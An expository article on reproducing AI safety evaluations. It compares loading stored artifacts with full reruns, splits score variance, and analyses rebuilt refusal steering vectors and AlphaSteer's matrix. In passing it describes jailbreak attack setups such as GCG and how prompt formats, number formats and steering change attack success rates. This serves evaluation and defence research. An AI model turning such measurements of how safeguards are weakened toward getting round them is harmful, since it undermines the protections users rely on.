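# Stored artifacts and full reruns in reproducing AI safety evaluations

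## What a reproduction tests when it starts from stored files

An AI safety evaluation measures how often a model does something its developers want to prevent, such as giving instructions for making a weapon, or how much a defence reduces that behaviour. A reproduction is a later attempt, usually by other people, to obtain the published measurement again. Most safety studies produce intermediate files between the raw data and the final number, such as a set of attack prompts, a matrix that alters the model's internal computation, the saved weights of a retrained model, or a file of labelled responses. Many authors release these files with their papers.

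An artifact is any file that researchers produce partway through a study and reuse later. A stored artifact is the authors' copy, which a second team downloads and uses unchanged. Rebuilding an artifact means producing it again from its inputs with the published procedure. A full rerun is a reproduction that starts from raw data and original model weights and rebuilds every artifact needed to compute the score.

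A matching score means something different when a team starts from stored files than when it reruns the full procedure. A team that loads a released matrix and obtains the published score has confirmed that this matrix gives that score on this model. It has learned nothing about whether the paper's procedure would produce a second matrix that works as well, which anyone who wants to use the method on a model without a released matrix needs to know.

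### The stages of a safety evaluation

To build a defence that makes a chat model refuse harmful requests, researchers may start with the model's weights and a list of harmful and harmless prompts. They run the prompts through the model and record its activations, the lists of numbers it computes at one layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). From these activations they compute the artifact that implements the defence. This may be a steering vector, a fixed direction that they add to or remove from the model's activations to change its behaviour, or a projection matrix, which keeps only the part of an activation that lies in a chosen set of directions. Other defences train the model further, in which case the artifact is a checkpoint, the saved weights of the trained model.

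With the defence in place, researchers send the model a set of harmful test requests and save its responses. A judge, which is a model or a rule, labels each response as harmful, safe, correct or a refusal. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that get a response the judge labels harmful. Studies of attacks have one more artifact, the attack prompts, which often come from a long automated search.

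A second team can enter this sequence at any point, and everything before the entry point comes from the authors.

| The reproduction starts from | The second team runs | A match confirms | Still untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored verdicts | The counting and the statistics | The score follows from the verdicts | The judge and everything before it |
| Stored responses | The judge, then the counting | The judge gives similar verdicts on the same texts | Whether the model would respond that way again |
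| A stored vector, matrix or checkpoint | Response generation and judging | This one artifact gives the published score | Whether the procedure yields similar artifacts |
| Stored activations | The computation of the vector or matrix, then the test | The formula turns these activations into a working artifact | The recording of activations and the choice of prompts |
| A stored prompt list and original weights | Everything after prompt selection | The procedure works on these prompts | Whether another selection of prompts would serve |
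| Raw data and original weights | The full rerun | The whole procedure gives a similar score | Other models and other kinds of data |

Starting a reproduction from an earlier stage always checks more code, but it does not always reveal more variation. If a steering vector is the difference between two average activations, a team that starts from stored activations will get the original vector back, apart from rounding, and will have checked only a subtraction. Variation enters where the procedure draws something at random: the sample of prompts, the order of training data, the starting point of an attack search, or the words the model samples in its responses. A reproduction can reveal that variation only if it starts before the random step. Later steps can also cause problems. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found in a human audit that judges make errors that can distort attack success rates.

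*ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) sets explicit rules for where a reproduction may start. Its benchmark has 1,029 reproduction tasks drawn from 36 general machine-learning papers; 631 require the full procedure and 398 require only an evaluation. A reproduction may start from an official checkpoint if the task permits it, but evaluating that checkpoint does not count as reproducing its training. Reproductions also can't use a score file that comes with the code as a measurement.

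### Repeating, reproducing and replicating

The usual terms do not distinguish loading stored files from rebuilding them. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, awards badges to papers whose results other teams have checked. Its *Artifact Review and Badging* defines three terms. Repeatability means that researchers can reliably repeat their own computation. Reproducibility means that an independent group can obtain the same result using the authors' artifacts. Replicability means that an independent group can obtain the same result using artifacts it develops completely on its own.

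In 2020, ACM swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability" to match usage in other sciences (ACM, *New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020), so older papers may use the two words in the opposite senses.

ACM also uses "artifact" broadly, for software, scripts and input data as well as intermediate results. A team that runs the authors' code from raw data and a team that downloads the finished matrix therefore both reproduce the result in ACM's sense. The current badge, whose wording sysartifacts' *Badges* reprints, requires only that the reproducing team obtained the main results "using, in part, artifacts provided by the author", without specifying which part. The first version of the policy, ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), was more explicit about the limits and called success with author-supplied artifacts "a weak form of reproducibility". It also required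 agreement within a tolerance suited to the type of experiment, rather than identical numbers.

Machine learning has a second scheme. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, reported on a reproducibility programme at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, and sorted checks by whether the data and the analysis stay the same:

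| | Same analysis | Different analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Same data | Reproducible | Robust |
| Different data | Replicable | Generalisable |

On this grid, a team is doing a reproduction whether it loads the old projection matrix or rebuilds it from the original prompts and code with a new random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). If the team draws new prompts from the same source, it is doing a replication. The grid is useful for asking whether a finding extends to new data, but it puts loading and rebuilding the matrix in the same top left cell, even though they are checks of very different strength. The terms "stored artifact" and "full rerun" distinguish these two checks, which neither vocabulary does.

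### Splitting the variance of a score

A little notation makes the difference exact. Let A be the artifact and S the final score. The procedure contains random steps, so A is a random draw from all the artifacts the procedure could have produced. The score depends on A and on everything that can vary during the test, such as which test prompts the authors sampled and which words the model happened to generate. The law of total variance then splits the variance of the score into two parts:

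Var(S) = E[Var(S | A)] + Var(E[S | A])

The term E[Var(S | A)] is the within-artifact variance, which is the variance of the scores when one artifact is tested many times, averaged over all possible artifacts. The term Var(E[S | A]) is the between-artifact variance, which measures how much the long-run average score differs from one artifact to the next.

A team that reuses one stored artifact a₁ can estimate Var(S | A = a₁), which is one of the values that the within-artifact term averages. The team cannot learn anything about the between-artifact variance, however often it repeats the test, because A never changes. In practice, the repeated scores often barely differ. If the model always picks its most probable next token, the judge is a fixed rule and the prompts are the same, the stored artifact returns virtually the same score every time, and this agreement is compatible with any amount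 of between-artifact variance.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applies the same law to ordinary language-model benchmarks, conditioning on the test question where the formula above conditions on the artifact. Repeated runs on a fixed set of questions measure the noise in the model's answers but not the noise from the choice of questions. In one of the paper's examples, model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and model B answers 52. Even if both models are deterministic and every repeat gives the same counts, a fresh draw of questions would move each count by about 5. A safety reproduction that reuses both the original matrix and the original test prompts therefore misses two sources of variation.

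Few studies have measured how large the between-artifact part of the variation is in practice. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a typical example, defines seed noise as the standard deviation of final scores over several training runs that differ only in their random seed. It judges this too expensive to measure for large models and substitutes the variation among the last few checkpoints of one run, which doesn't measure differences between runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) did repeat the training, in a language-training project unrelated to safety. It kept the data, recipe, benchmark and number of steps the same, made the model's choice of words deterministic, and let the seed change only the starting values of the trained add-on weights and the order of the data. The spread between training runs was roughly twice the sampling error that papers usually quote.

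### An invented example with five matrices

In an invented example, a group publishes a defence that computes a projection matrix from a random sample of prompts. The group runs the procedure five times, with a new sample each time, and tests each matrix on 200 harmful requests. The attack success rates, meaning the share of requests that get a harmful answer, are 4, 6, 9, 22 and 31%. Their mean is 14.4% and their standard deviation is 11.6 percentage points. The standard deviation measures the rebuild spread, which is how much the final score varies when researchers rebuild an artifact several times.

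The group releases the first matrix. A second team downloads it, runs the test and also finds 4%. Being careful, the team adds a sampling error, which for a proportion of 0.04 on 200 prompts is

√(0.04 × 0.96 / 200) ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 points.

The figure of 4%, with an error of 1.4 points, is correct for the first matrix but badly wrong for the method, since two of the five builds differ from it by 13 and 19 times that error. More test prompts would not help, because even 20,000 would only make the score of that one matrix more precise, reducing its error to 0.14 points.

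The variance of the five scores is 135.3 squared points. The binomial sampling variance, averaged over the five builds, is about 5.6, so about 130 of the 135 comes from differences between the matrices if each build was tested on its own random draw of prompts. If all the builds shared one set of prompts, the sampling part is usually smaller, because a hard set is hard for every build. The team that reused the first matrix could see a variance of 1.9. The standard deviation of 11.6 is uncertain because it comes from only five builds, and the section on rerunning an evaluation gives an interval computed from them.

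Real evaluations often use fewer prompts than the 200 in the example. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) list published evaluations that use 40, 50 and 100, and calculate that 75 successes in 150 trials give a 95% interval of about 42 to 58%. They rightly ask authors to report such intervals. But these intervals cover the uncertainty from sampling prompts, and a reader who assumes they also cover the method makes the second team's mistake.

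Some methods vary so little between training runs that a single run is informative. *DACE* (2026) describes a defence that trains an attacking and a defending model against each other. The paper reports results from three seeds on one 7-billion-parameter model, and compares them with the published run of a rival method, MAGIC, plus two reruns of its own. The two methods' core safety scores differed by one to two orders of magnitude more than the spread between seeds. On two secondary measures, compliance with harmless requests and instruction following, the paper attributes any ordering of the methods to noise. A method can therefore be stable enough to compare from single runs on one measure but not on another. The main tables still report single runs, and the paper does not repeat the seeds on its other two models.

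### Selection of the released build

The invented group released its first matrix, which happened to be its best. Had it released the best one on purpose, the score would carry a bias of predictable size. For five independent draws from a normal distribution, the best is expected to lie 1.16 standard deviations better than the average draw. The figure is 0.56 for two draws and 1.54 for ten. With a mean of 14.4% and a standard deviation of 11.6 points, a method whose builds followed a normal distribution would show an expected best-of-five score of about 0.9%. (The five invented scores are lopsided, and the best of them lies only 0.89 standard deviations below their mean.)

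If the authors release the best of five builds and somebody makes a sixth, the sixth has a five in six chance of scoring worse than the released one. This holds for any continuous distribution of scores, because each of the six builds is equally likely to be the best. A lower score from a rebuild is therefore the normal outcome, even without a bug.

Selection can also happen without bad faith. A researcher who adjusts a pipeline until the defence works and then saves the matrix has selected a build, even without listing five and choosing among them. The resulting bias is hard to detect because reusing the file reproduces it. When a build is chosen by a noisy test score, part of its lead is luck in the test and disappears on new prompts, while the rest comes from the artifact itself and remains. Under the normal model, the fraction that remains equals the between-artifact share of the variance,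 which is about 96% in the example. A second team that loaded the stored matrix could therefore find nearly the whole advantage intact, even with entirely new test prompts.

### Four explanations of a gap

Suppose now that the stored matrix gives 4% and a rebuilt one gives 22%. There are four explanations, and they call for different responses: the method is unstable, the rerun is incomplete, the environment has changed, or somebody made a coding error. Wang and colleagues write the result of a reproduction attempt as

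Y = μ + D + ε

where μ is the expected result of the experiment as specified, D is a shift caused by departures from the specification, and ε is random variation with a mean of zero. Instability is a large ε. Incomplete reruns, changed environments and coding errors all contribute to D. Averaging over many attempts shrinks the effect of ε and leaves a persistent D untouched, which is why repetition alone cannot settle the cause.

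An unstable method gives different scores when the same people follow the same steps on the same machines. In *ReproBridge*, five people independently carried out each task. Of the 1,463 tasks examined, 1,029 gave results compatible with the published score. For 328 of those 1,029, the highest and lowest of the five results differed by more than a tenth of the published value, or the published value was zero, which the team automatically counted as variable. Variation this large is fairly common even among results that reproduce.

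An incomplete rerun skips, shortens or guesses a step. One AI agent in the benchmark had 24 hours to work on a paper called LiME, faced 5,949 training steps and 47 evaluation splits, and never reached the accuracy measurements. Guessed settings are harder to notice. Beyer and colleagues ran a standard automated attack, GCG, against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using several setups that a competent researcher might have chosen. The attack success rate was 77% with Meta's recommended prompt format and 85% with the default format of a popular software library. It fell to 47% without a system message (the standing instructions placed before a conversation). Pineau and colleagues cite a survey in which 85% of results reproduced when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. Missing details like these may help explain that gap, though Pineau and colleagues add that authors who knew their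 results were sound may have been more willing to help.

The environment consists of the hardware, software libraries, number formats and any company-hosted models that an experiment uses. In the same GCG tests, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers lowered the rate from 77% to 71%. Hosted models can also change without notice. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the success rate of one set of stored attack prompts on OpenAI's GPT models fell to about 5% after the prompts were released, probably because of safety patches. Storing the prompts does not prevent this problem, because it does not preserve the model they were tested on.

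Coding errors can occur in the original study, the released code or the reproduction. The released code for one paper in *ReproBridge* silently gave all 10,000 validation images the same label. An agent that ran the code as supplied measured a loss of 8.898. After the repair, the loss was 2.288, close to the paper's 2.303, so the published number was sound. For stored artifacts, an error in the code that built a matrix is more worrying, because everyone who loads the matrix inherits the error and still matches the published score. Pineau and colleagues similarly note that rerunning released code can repeat its mistakes, so it is useful to rewrite the algorithm from the paper's description.

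The four explanations can also occur together. Five rebuilds that scatter widely around 14% suggest instability. If all five land near 22%, either the rebuilds departed from the original procedure or the released build was so lucky that later builds don't come close to its result. Finding where a departure occurred requires a comparison at each stage of the pipeline, as described in the section on rerunning an evaluation.

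### Why stored files are still useful

Released files still make a study easier to check at every stage, most obviously because they reduce the compute required. By Beyer and colleagues' count, GCG with its default settings needs 256,000 forward passes and 500 backward passes for each prompt. Testing a stored attack prompt takes one response and one verdict, so a group without the compute to run the search can still find out whether the prompts work.

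Stored files also permit checks with an exact answer. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, wanted to show that a published way of summarising steering effects gives misleading results. He copied the summary's formulas from the released analysis code and applied them to saved model outputs. Before drawing any conclusion, he compared each recomputed effect with the recorded value, and the largest difference was 0.0 in all seven sets of measurements. He could therefore attribute his later findings to the formulas rather than to an error in his copy of them. A full rerun cannot provide this certainty, because new responses would have shifted every number slightly and the cause would have been open to dispute.

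The stored artifact is what the paper studied. If the authors claim that their matrix blocks one kind of request and leaves another alone, a team needs that matrix to confirm the claim as they made it. The artifact also serves as a control when a rebuild gives a different score. A team that finds 22% with its own matrix can load the authors' matrix on the same machine, with the same prompts and the same judge. If the score returns to 4%, the testing code and the environment are unlikely to be at fault, and the team can focus on the steps that built the matrix and on chance. If the authors had kept only the number, nobody could tell whether 4% came from a lucky build or a counting mistake.

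## Steering vectors extracted again from new prompts

A rebuilt steering vector differs from the stored one partly because the second team used different prompts. Most steering vectors are differences between two averages, so a team can use the usual formula for sampling error to predict how much the new prompts will change the vector. Experiments have produced mixed results on whether the safety score changes too.

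### Difference in means

To find a vector for refusal, researchers collect one set of prompts that call for a refusal and one set that the model should answer. They run both sets through the model, record one activation per prompt, average within each set and subtract:

v = (mean of h(x) over the refusal prompts) − (mean of h(x) over the harmless prompts)

Here h(x) is the activation for prompt x at one chosen layer and token. Researchers call the resulting vector v a refusal direction. The same subtraction gives vectors for other traits, such as power-seeking, and all such vectors are called contrastive steering vectors. A program steers the model by adding αv to its activations, where the number α sets the strength.

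A steering vector depends on the layer and token it is extracted from, as well as on the prompts. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) picked the layer and token for each model by trying candidates on held-out prompts. A full rerun has to repeat that search. If the search leads to a different layer, comparing the new vector with the stored one means little, because models represent the same content differently from layer to layer. For Google's Gemma-2-9b-it, the team counted back from the end of the prompt to a token in the chat template, the fixed text that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. A software update that adds a token to the template can change which token is read without any error message. The steering strength was 100 on Gemma and 2.5 on Llama-3-8B, both with vectors scaled to length one, so a published strength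 is useless without the model and scaling it belongs to.

### The expected cosine between two extractions

Researchers usually compare two vectors by their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if opposite. Suppose two teams each independently draw n prompts per set from the same sources. Let δ be the difference they would find with unlimited prompts. They obtain v₁ = δ + e₁ and v₂ = δ + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are errors due to their particular prompts.

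Let m be the squared length of δ. Let T be the variance of the activations around their mean, summed over all coordinates and over both prompt sets. Averaging over n prompts divides this variance by n, so each error has an expected squared length of T/n. The errors are independent and average to zero, so the terms that multiply one error by the other, or an error by δ, vanish in expectation:

E[v₁ · v₂] = m

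E[|v₁|²] = E[|v₂|²] = m + T/n

Dividing the inner product by the product of the two lengths gives

cos(v₁, v₂) ≈ m / (m + T/n)

The approximation works well when the noise is spread over many directions, because the lengths and the inner product then stay close to their expected values.

With m = 4 and T = 400, the cosine between the two vectors is 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5 at n = 100 and 4/(4 + 0.4) ≈ 0.91 at n = 1,000. A cosine of 0.99 would take 9,900 prompts per set. Each vector is closer to the true difference δ than to the other vector, because only its own error separates it from δ. Its cosine with δ is the square root of the cosine between the two vectors, or 0.71 at n = 100.

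Shared prompts raise the cosine. If both teams use the same 100 harmless prompts, and that set contributes half of T, the error it causes is common to both vectors and the cosine rises from 0.5 to (4 + 2)/(4 + 4) = 0.75. If the second team reuses the first team's whole prompt list, the cosine is 1 at any n, apart from rounding. Using matched pairs, each with one question and two opposite answers, also raises the cosine, because much of the variation between questions cancels in the subtraction and T is smaller.

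### Evidence of fragility

An early doubt about steering vectors was whether one vector would work reliably on many inputs. *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) cites findings by Tan and colleagues (2024) and Braun and colleagues (2025) that a vector's effect can vary between inputs, fail when the prompt changes, or even be the opposite of what was intended. Because this variation occurs with a single vector, a team can detect it by testing the stored vector on new inputs. It doesn't imply that extracting the vector again would change the average score.

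Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, changed the data behind the vector instead. They steered three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on six behaviours, including power-seeking and survival instinct, using 800 pairs of examples per behaviour for extraction and 200 for testing. They then corrupted a growing share of the 800 pairs and ran each setting three times. They mainly measured how much steering widened the gap between the model's scores for two multiple-choice answers, not an attack success rate.

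Steering mostly withstood damage to 10–20% of the pairs but could deteriorate sharply beyond that. The effect depended heavily on the kind of damage. Replacing examples with random characters shortened the vector but hardly turned it, and had little effect on behaviour. Swapping the labels within pairs also shortened the vector much more than it turned it. This is because, if a fraction p of the pairs has swapped labels, the expected difference is (1 − p)δ − pδ = (1 − 2p)δ, which still points along δ but at p = 0.2 has only 60% of its length. Examples of another behaviour did turn the vector, and often strengthened that behaviour.

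These experiments imitate mistakes in data preparation, so they should be grouped with incomplete reruns and coding errors, not with unstable methods. If the original script had swapped a fifth of the labels, a team that rebuilt the vector correctly and used the published strength would steer about 1.7 times as hard as the original team did. When Anderson and colleagues increased the extraction set to 8,068 pairs, the results varied much less between runs, as expected from the T/n term, but the damage from mislabelled examples and examples of other behaviours remained. An averaging method that gives less weight to distant points removed most of this damage, except when the other behaviour resembled the intended one.

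*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), an audit of difference-in-means vectors, provides the closest evidence on safety scores. It found that the vectors change how often jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) succeed, and that the changes are larger in larger models. The audit traced these changes to interference with refusal. Removing the refusal component from the vectors reduced the changes but did not fully restore the original level of safety. Steering also made models refuse harmless requests more often.

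The audit compares a steered model with an unsteered one, so it does not measure the spread between rebuilds, but it does suggest one way rebuilds could differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team extracts a politeness vector with m = 4, T = 400 and n = 100, that the true vector has no refusal component, and that a quarter of the noise variance lies along the refusal direction. The refusal component of each rebuilt vector then has a standard deviation of √(100/100) = 1, half the length of the true politeness difference. One extraction could make the model refuse more and the next could make it refuse less, although both make it politer. No study discussed here has measured this effect.

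### Ten draws from the same pool

Bodin and colleagues came close to a controlled comparison of rebuilt steering vectors. They pooled seven safety datasets, drew 128 refusals and 128 compliant examples at random, computed a refusal vector and scaled it to length one. They did this ten times for each of two 8-billion-parameter models, Tülu-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They kept the layer, token position, test prompts and judge the same throughout. The tests used 100 prompts from each of five benchmarks, two with harmful requests and three with harmless ones.

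The steerability score averages the share of harmful requests where the model switches from refusing to answering and the share of harmless requests where it switches from answering to refusing. A request counts if the model switches at any tested steering strength while still writing coherent text.

| Examples behind the vector | Tülu-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Ten random draws from the pool | 0.949 to 0.981 | 0.929 to 0.965 |
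| WildGuardMix only | 0.990 | 0.960 |
| Do-Not-Answer only | 0.730 | 0.667 |
| CoCoNot, compliant examples from outside Tülu's training data | 0.924 | 0.867 |
| CoCoNot, both sets from Tülu's training data | 0.658 | 0.552 |
| None (a random direction) | 0.182 | 0.083 |

The scores of the ten draws had a standard deviation of about 0.01 on each model, so by this measure the method is stable. The choice of dataset made far more difference. The two CoCoNot rows show the risk of rerunning a study from its description. A team that knows the dataset's name but guesses where the compliant examples came from could be off by 0.27 on Tülu because its rerun is incomplete. The token position also mattered. With one further set of written refusals, the vector scored 0.168 on Tülu when the researchers read the activation at the answer letter and 0.459 when they averaged it over the answer.

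The steerability score hides some variation between draws. It counts a request if any strength works, so a vector that needs slightly more strength than another gets the same score. Published attack success rates are normally measured at one strength. At a strength in the middle of the tested range, Llama complied with 54% of the harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark under one draw and 74% under another. The same comparison on Tülu gives 69% and 80% for two of the draws. Every draw was tested on the same 100 requests, and the model always chose its most probable next token, so on Llama, changing only the sample of examples changed the verdict on at least 20 requests. At a higher strength, the gap between the two Llama draws narrowed to 78% and 87%, but more than a tenth of the responses were breaking down.

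The vectors were very similar. On Llama, the vector from a draw had a cosine of 0.972 with the vector from the whole pool. The pool contains thousands of examples, so its sampling error is small, and the vectors from two independent draws should have a cosine of about 0.972² ≈ 0.945 with each other. Solving the formula for T/m at n = 128 gives roughly 7.5, compared with 100 in the invented example above. If T/m is this low for other refusal vectors, 75 prompts per set are enough to reach a cosine of 0.91, which took 1,000 prompts in the invented example.

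### Directions for different kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm, such as a missing detail in the question or a request for something they cannot do. Joad and colleagues computed one direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma, using 32 prompts of that kind and 32 harmless prompts. The cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular.

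Sampling error from using so few prompts accounts for part of this, but probably not most of it. At the noise level estimated from *Genesis Steering*, two extractions of the same direction from 32 prompts per set would have a cosine of about 0.81. Most of the 11 directions also shared their pool of harmless prompts, which should have raised the cosines. This comparison is rough because the noise estimate comes from a different model.

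The team then added each direction to the model's activations on 200 test prompts, half harmful or otherwise unsuitable for a normal answer and half harmless. All 11 directions gave much the same trade-off. At higher strengths, the model refused more of the prompts it should refuse, but also more of the harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing information. An attack success rate does not measure these differences, because the judge labels both styles as refusals.

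Near the top of the range of strengths, the model refuses almost everything, so the directions' effects can differ only slightly and their agreement is weak evidence. Agreement at lower strengths is more informative, although the directions for non-safety refusals saturated somewhat more slowly.

The result was different when Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction from the activations. Refusals of harmful requests collapsed, but the model still refused about 30 to 50% of the prompts in four categories unrelated to safety. Vectors that are interchangeable when added can therefore have different effects when removed, so a reproduction has to test a rebuilt vector with the same operation as the original paper.

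A shared component would explain both results. If 11 directions have pairwise cosines of 0.5 because each combines one common part with a part of its own, each has a cosine of √0.5 ≈ 0.71 with the common part. Adding any of them at sufficient strength pushes the model along the common part, while removing one leaves the others' separate parts in place. The team's analysis with sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a small number of active features, fits this explanation because it found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal and a longer list of features specific to particular styles.

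### How different vectors can have the same effect

Sampling noise can lower the cosine a lot while hardly changing the model's behaviour. With m = 4, T = 400 and n = 100 as before, suppose that the noise is spread evenly over 4,000 dimensions and that behaviour depends only on the component along the true difference δ. That component averages 2. The noise variance along any one direction is 400/4,000 = 0.1, so the component's standard deviation is √(0.1/100) ≈ 0.03, or 1.6% of its mean. The two vectors therefore have practically the same effect at the same strength, even though their cosine is only 0.5.

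This holds if the team adds each vector at its original length. Scaling the vectors to length one changes the result, because noise makes a vector longer. The noisy vector has an expected squared length of 8, so after scaling, only 71% of the nominal strength lies along δ. A cleaner vector rebuilt from 1,000 prompts would have 95% along δ, and so would have a stronger effect at the same nominal strength.

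Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a more general argument. A steering vector is identifiable if no other vector, apart from rescaled copies, produces the same outputs. For small interventions, the change in the model's logits, its raw scores for each possible next token, is approximately αJv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activations. If some vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then

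J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and v + v₀ has the same effect as v. Any multiple of v₀ works too, so infinitely many vectors share the same behaviour, and tests of behaviour cannot determine which of them is the "real" one. A rebuilt vector could then differ greatly from the stored one and still return the published score.

The algebra is sound, but applying it to a whole evaluation requires a direction that has no effect on *any* prompt, and J changes from prompt to prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of the inert space from the activations of 200 prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, activations varied appreciably in only about 60 of 4,096 directions. However, 200 activations can vary in at most 199 directions around their mean, so the method would give a large inert space for any model of this width. Adding a vector along a direction in which activations rarely vary may also have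 a strong effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify the link between variation and effect.

Their behavioural tests covered five traits, including formality and sentiment, on Llama and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with 50 prompt pairs per vector. Adding random directions at right angles to a vector changed the trait scores little. The average Cohen's d (the difference in mean scores divided by the standard deviation) was 0.12 on Llama and 0.13 on Qwen, and a value of 0.2 counts as small. They also compared the difference-in-means vector with one from principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the activations vary most. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but every Cohen's d stayed below 0.27.

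Those effect sizes compare two steered models, so they would also be small if neither vector had changed the trait score much. It is natural to suspect this when two vectors point in nearly opposite directions but appear to have the same effect. In a further test with changed topics and genres, Cohen's d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on the original kind of prompt. The paper attributes this to the variability of the classifiers, but greater variability in the scores would by itself make Cohen's d smaller.

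The logits did change. For formality on Qwen, the steering vector moved them by a distance of 43.7, and adding a random direction of the same length moved them by another 40.9. The paper stresses that replacing the steering vector with a random one moved them further, by 57.8. But a replacement removes one effect and adds another. If the two effects were at right angles, the logits would move by √(43.7² + 40.9²) ≈ 59.9. The extra distance therefore doesn't show that the added direction had no effect. The experiments support a weaker claim, that quite different vectors can get similar scores from a coarse classifier. This may well hold for refusal, where a judge also reduces a whole response to one label, but none of the five traits tested was refusal.

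### Interpreting a cosine between a stored and a rebuilt vector

A cosine is most useful for checking whether the rebuild followed the original procedure. The second team can estimate T from the spread of its own activations. It can then estimate m by subtracting T/n from the squared length of its vector, since that length includes the noise. If the authors used n₁ prompts per set and the team used n₂ new ones, the expected cosine is

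m / √((m + T/n₁)(m + T/n₂))

With m = 4, T = 400, 100 prompts in the original and 1,000 in the rebuild, this gives a cosine of 0.67. Even unlimited new prompts would raise it only to 0.71, because the error in the stored vector would remain. A team that expects a cosine near 1 would wrongly conclude it had made a mistake.

A cosine far below the prediction suggests that the two procedures differ. In this example, a value near −0.67 would suggest that a coding error swapped the prompt sets. A value near zero suggests that the procedures used different layers, tokens or templates, possibly because the rerun was incomplete or the environment changed. Chance variation in the prompts would produce a value close to the prediction. However, cosine does not measure length, and Anderson and colleagues' mislabelled data show that a vector can become much shorter while its direction barely changes.

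The safety score is harder to infer from a cosine. The two Llama draws with 54% and 74% compliance came from a group whose vectors should typically have a cosine of about 0.945 with one another, so even a cosine that high can leave a 20-point gap at a fixed strength. A low cosine doesn't settle the score either. When Bodin and colleagues built vectors from examples selected by various scores, the Tülu vectors had cosines as low as 0.814 with the pool's vector but steered as well as random draws. On Llama, one selected vector had a cosine of 0.646, and its steerability was 0.489, compared with 0.950 for the pool. That vector came from sets with an unequal mix of datasets, so it partly captured the difference between sources. The score depends on which direction the vector has turned towards, and a cosine measures only the size of the angle.

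To check the score, the team has to run the safety test with several rebuilt vectors. It can run each one at the published strength and again after scaling it to the stored vector's length. If only the rescaled vectors reproduce the published rate, the gap comes from the size of the intervention, and the team can look for the cause in the labels, the scaling or the number of prompts.

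## AlphaSteer and its refusal-steering matrices

*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, ICLR 2026) makes refusal steering depend on the prompt, whereas a fixed refusal vector steers harmful and harmless prompts alike. The method computes a matrix that maps the activation of a benign prompt to nearly zero and the activation of a harmful prompt to a refusal vector. The paper reports significantly better safety across several jailbreak attacks without a loss of general capabilities.

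AlphaSteer's refusal-steering matrix depends on more inputs than a steering vector does. Building it requires a sample of benign prompts, a sample of harmful prompts, a refusal vector and a rule for deciding which directions benign prompts leave unused. A rebuilt matrix can differ from the original if any of these changes.

### Building the matrix

The construction starts with N benign prompts. At one layer of the model, each prompt gives an activation h, a column of d numbers (d is 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B). Setting these columns side by side gives a matrix H_b, from which a program computes

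C = H_b H_bᵀ / N

C must be computed from the benign activations without subtracting their average, so it is not a true covariance, although researchers often call it one. If a program subtracted the average, the later steps would cancel only the variation around it, and every benign prompt would still receive the same push. Many library covariance functions subtract the average by default, so a team that reimplements the method from its description could easily make this error.

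The eigenvectors of C are d perpendicular directions u₁, u₂, …, u_d. Each has an eigenvalue sᵢ, which is the average squared component of the benign activations along uᵢ. A small eigenvalue means that benign prompts hardly use that direction. Taking the k directions with the smallest eigenvalues as null gives the projection matrix

P = u₁u₁ᵀ + u₂u₂ᵀ + … + u_k u_kᵀ

The product Ph is the part of an activation that lies in the null directions. It should be close to zero for a benign prompt and may be much larger for a harmful one. AlphaEdit, a method for changing facts a model has learned, uses the same kind of projection.

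A strict null space contains only directions with an eigenvalue of exactly zero. Once the benign sample is larger than d, there are usually no such directions, because the activations vary a little in every direction. Sheng and colleagues require the correction to be nearly zero on benign prompts, which in practice means treating small eigenvalues as zero. An implementation can keep a fixed share of the directions, starting from the smallest eigenvalue, or keep every direction whose eigenvalue falls below a threshold. A published cut-off is of little use unless the paper also specifies which rule it applies to.

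The last ingredient is a refusal vector r, such as the difference in means from the previous section. A regression then looks for a matrix Δ that sends the null part of every harmful activation to r. It minimises

Σ |ΔPhⱼ − r|² + β|ΔP|²

where the sum runs over the harmful prompts and the penalty β discourages large entries. When the model runs, the program replaces each activation h at that layer with

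h' = h + λΔPh

where λ sets the overall strength.

### One refusal vector with a variable strength

The matrix Δ has d² entries, but because the regression aims at the same vector r for every harmful prompt, its solution has a simple form. If H_m holds the harmful activations as columns and **1** is a column of ones, then

ΔP = r aᵀ, with a = (P H_m H_mᵀ P + βI)⁻¹ P H_m **1**

and the update becomes

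h' = h + λ(a · h) r

AlphaSteer therefore adds an ordinary refusal vector multiplied by a number, a · h. The regression fits this number to 1 on harmful prompts, and P should keep it near 0 on benign ones.

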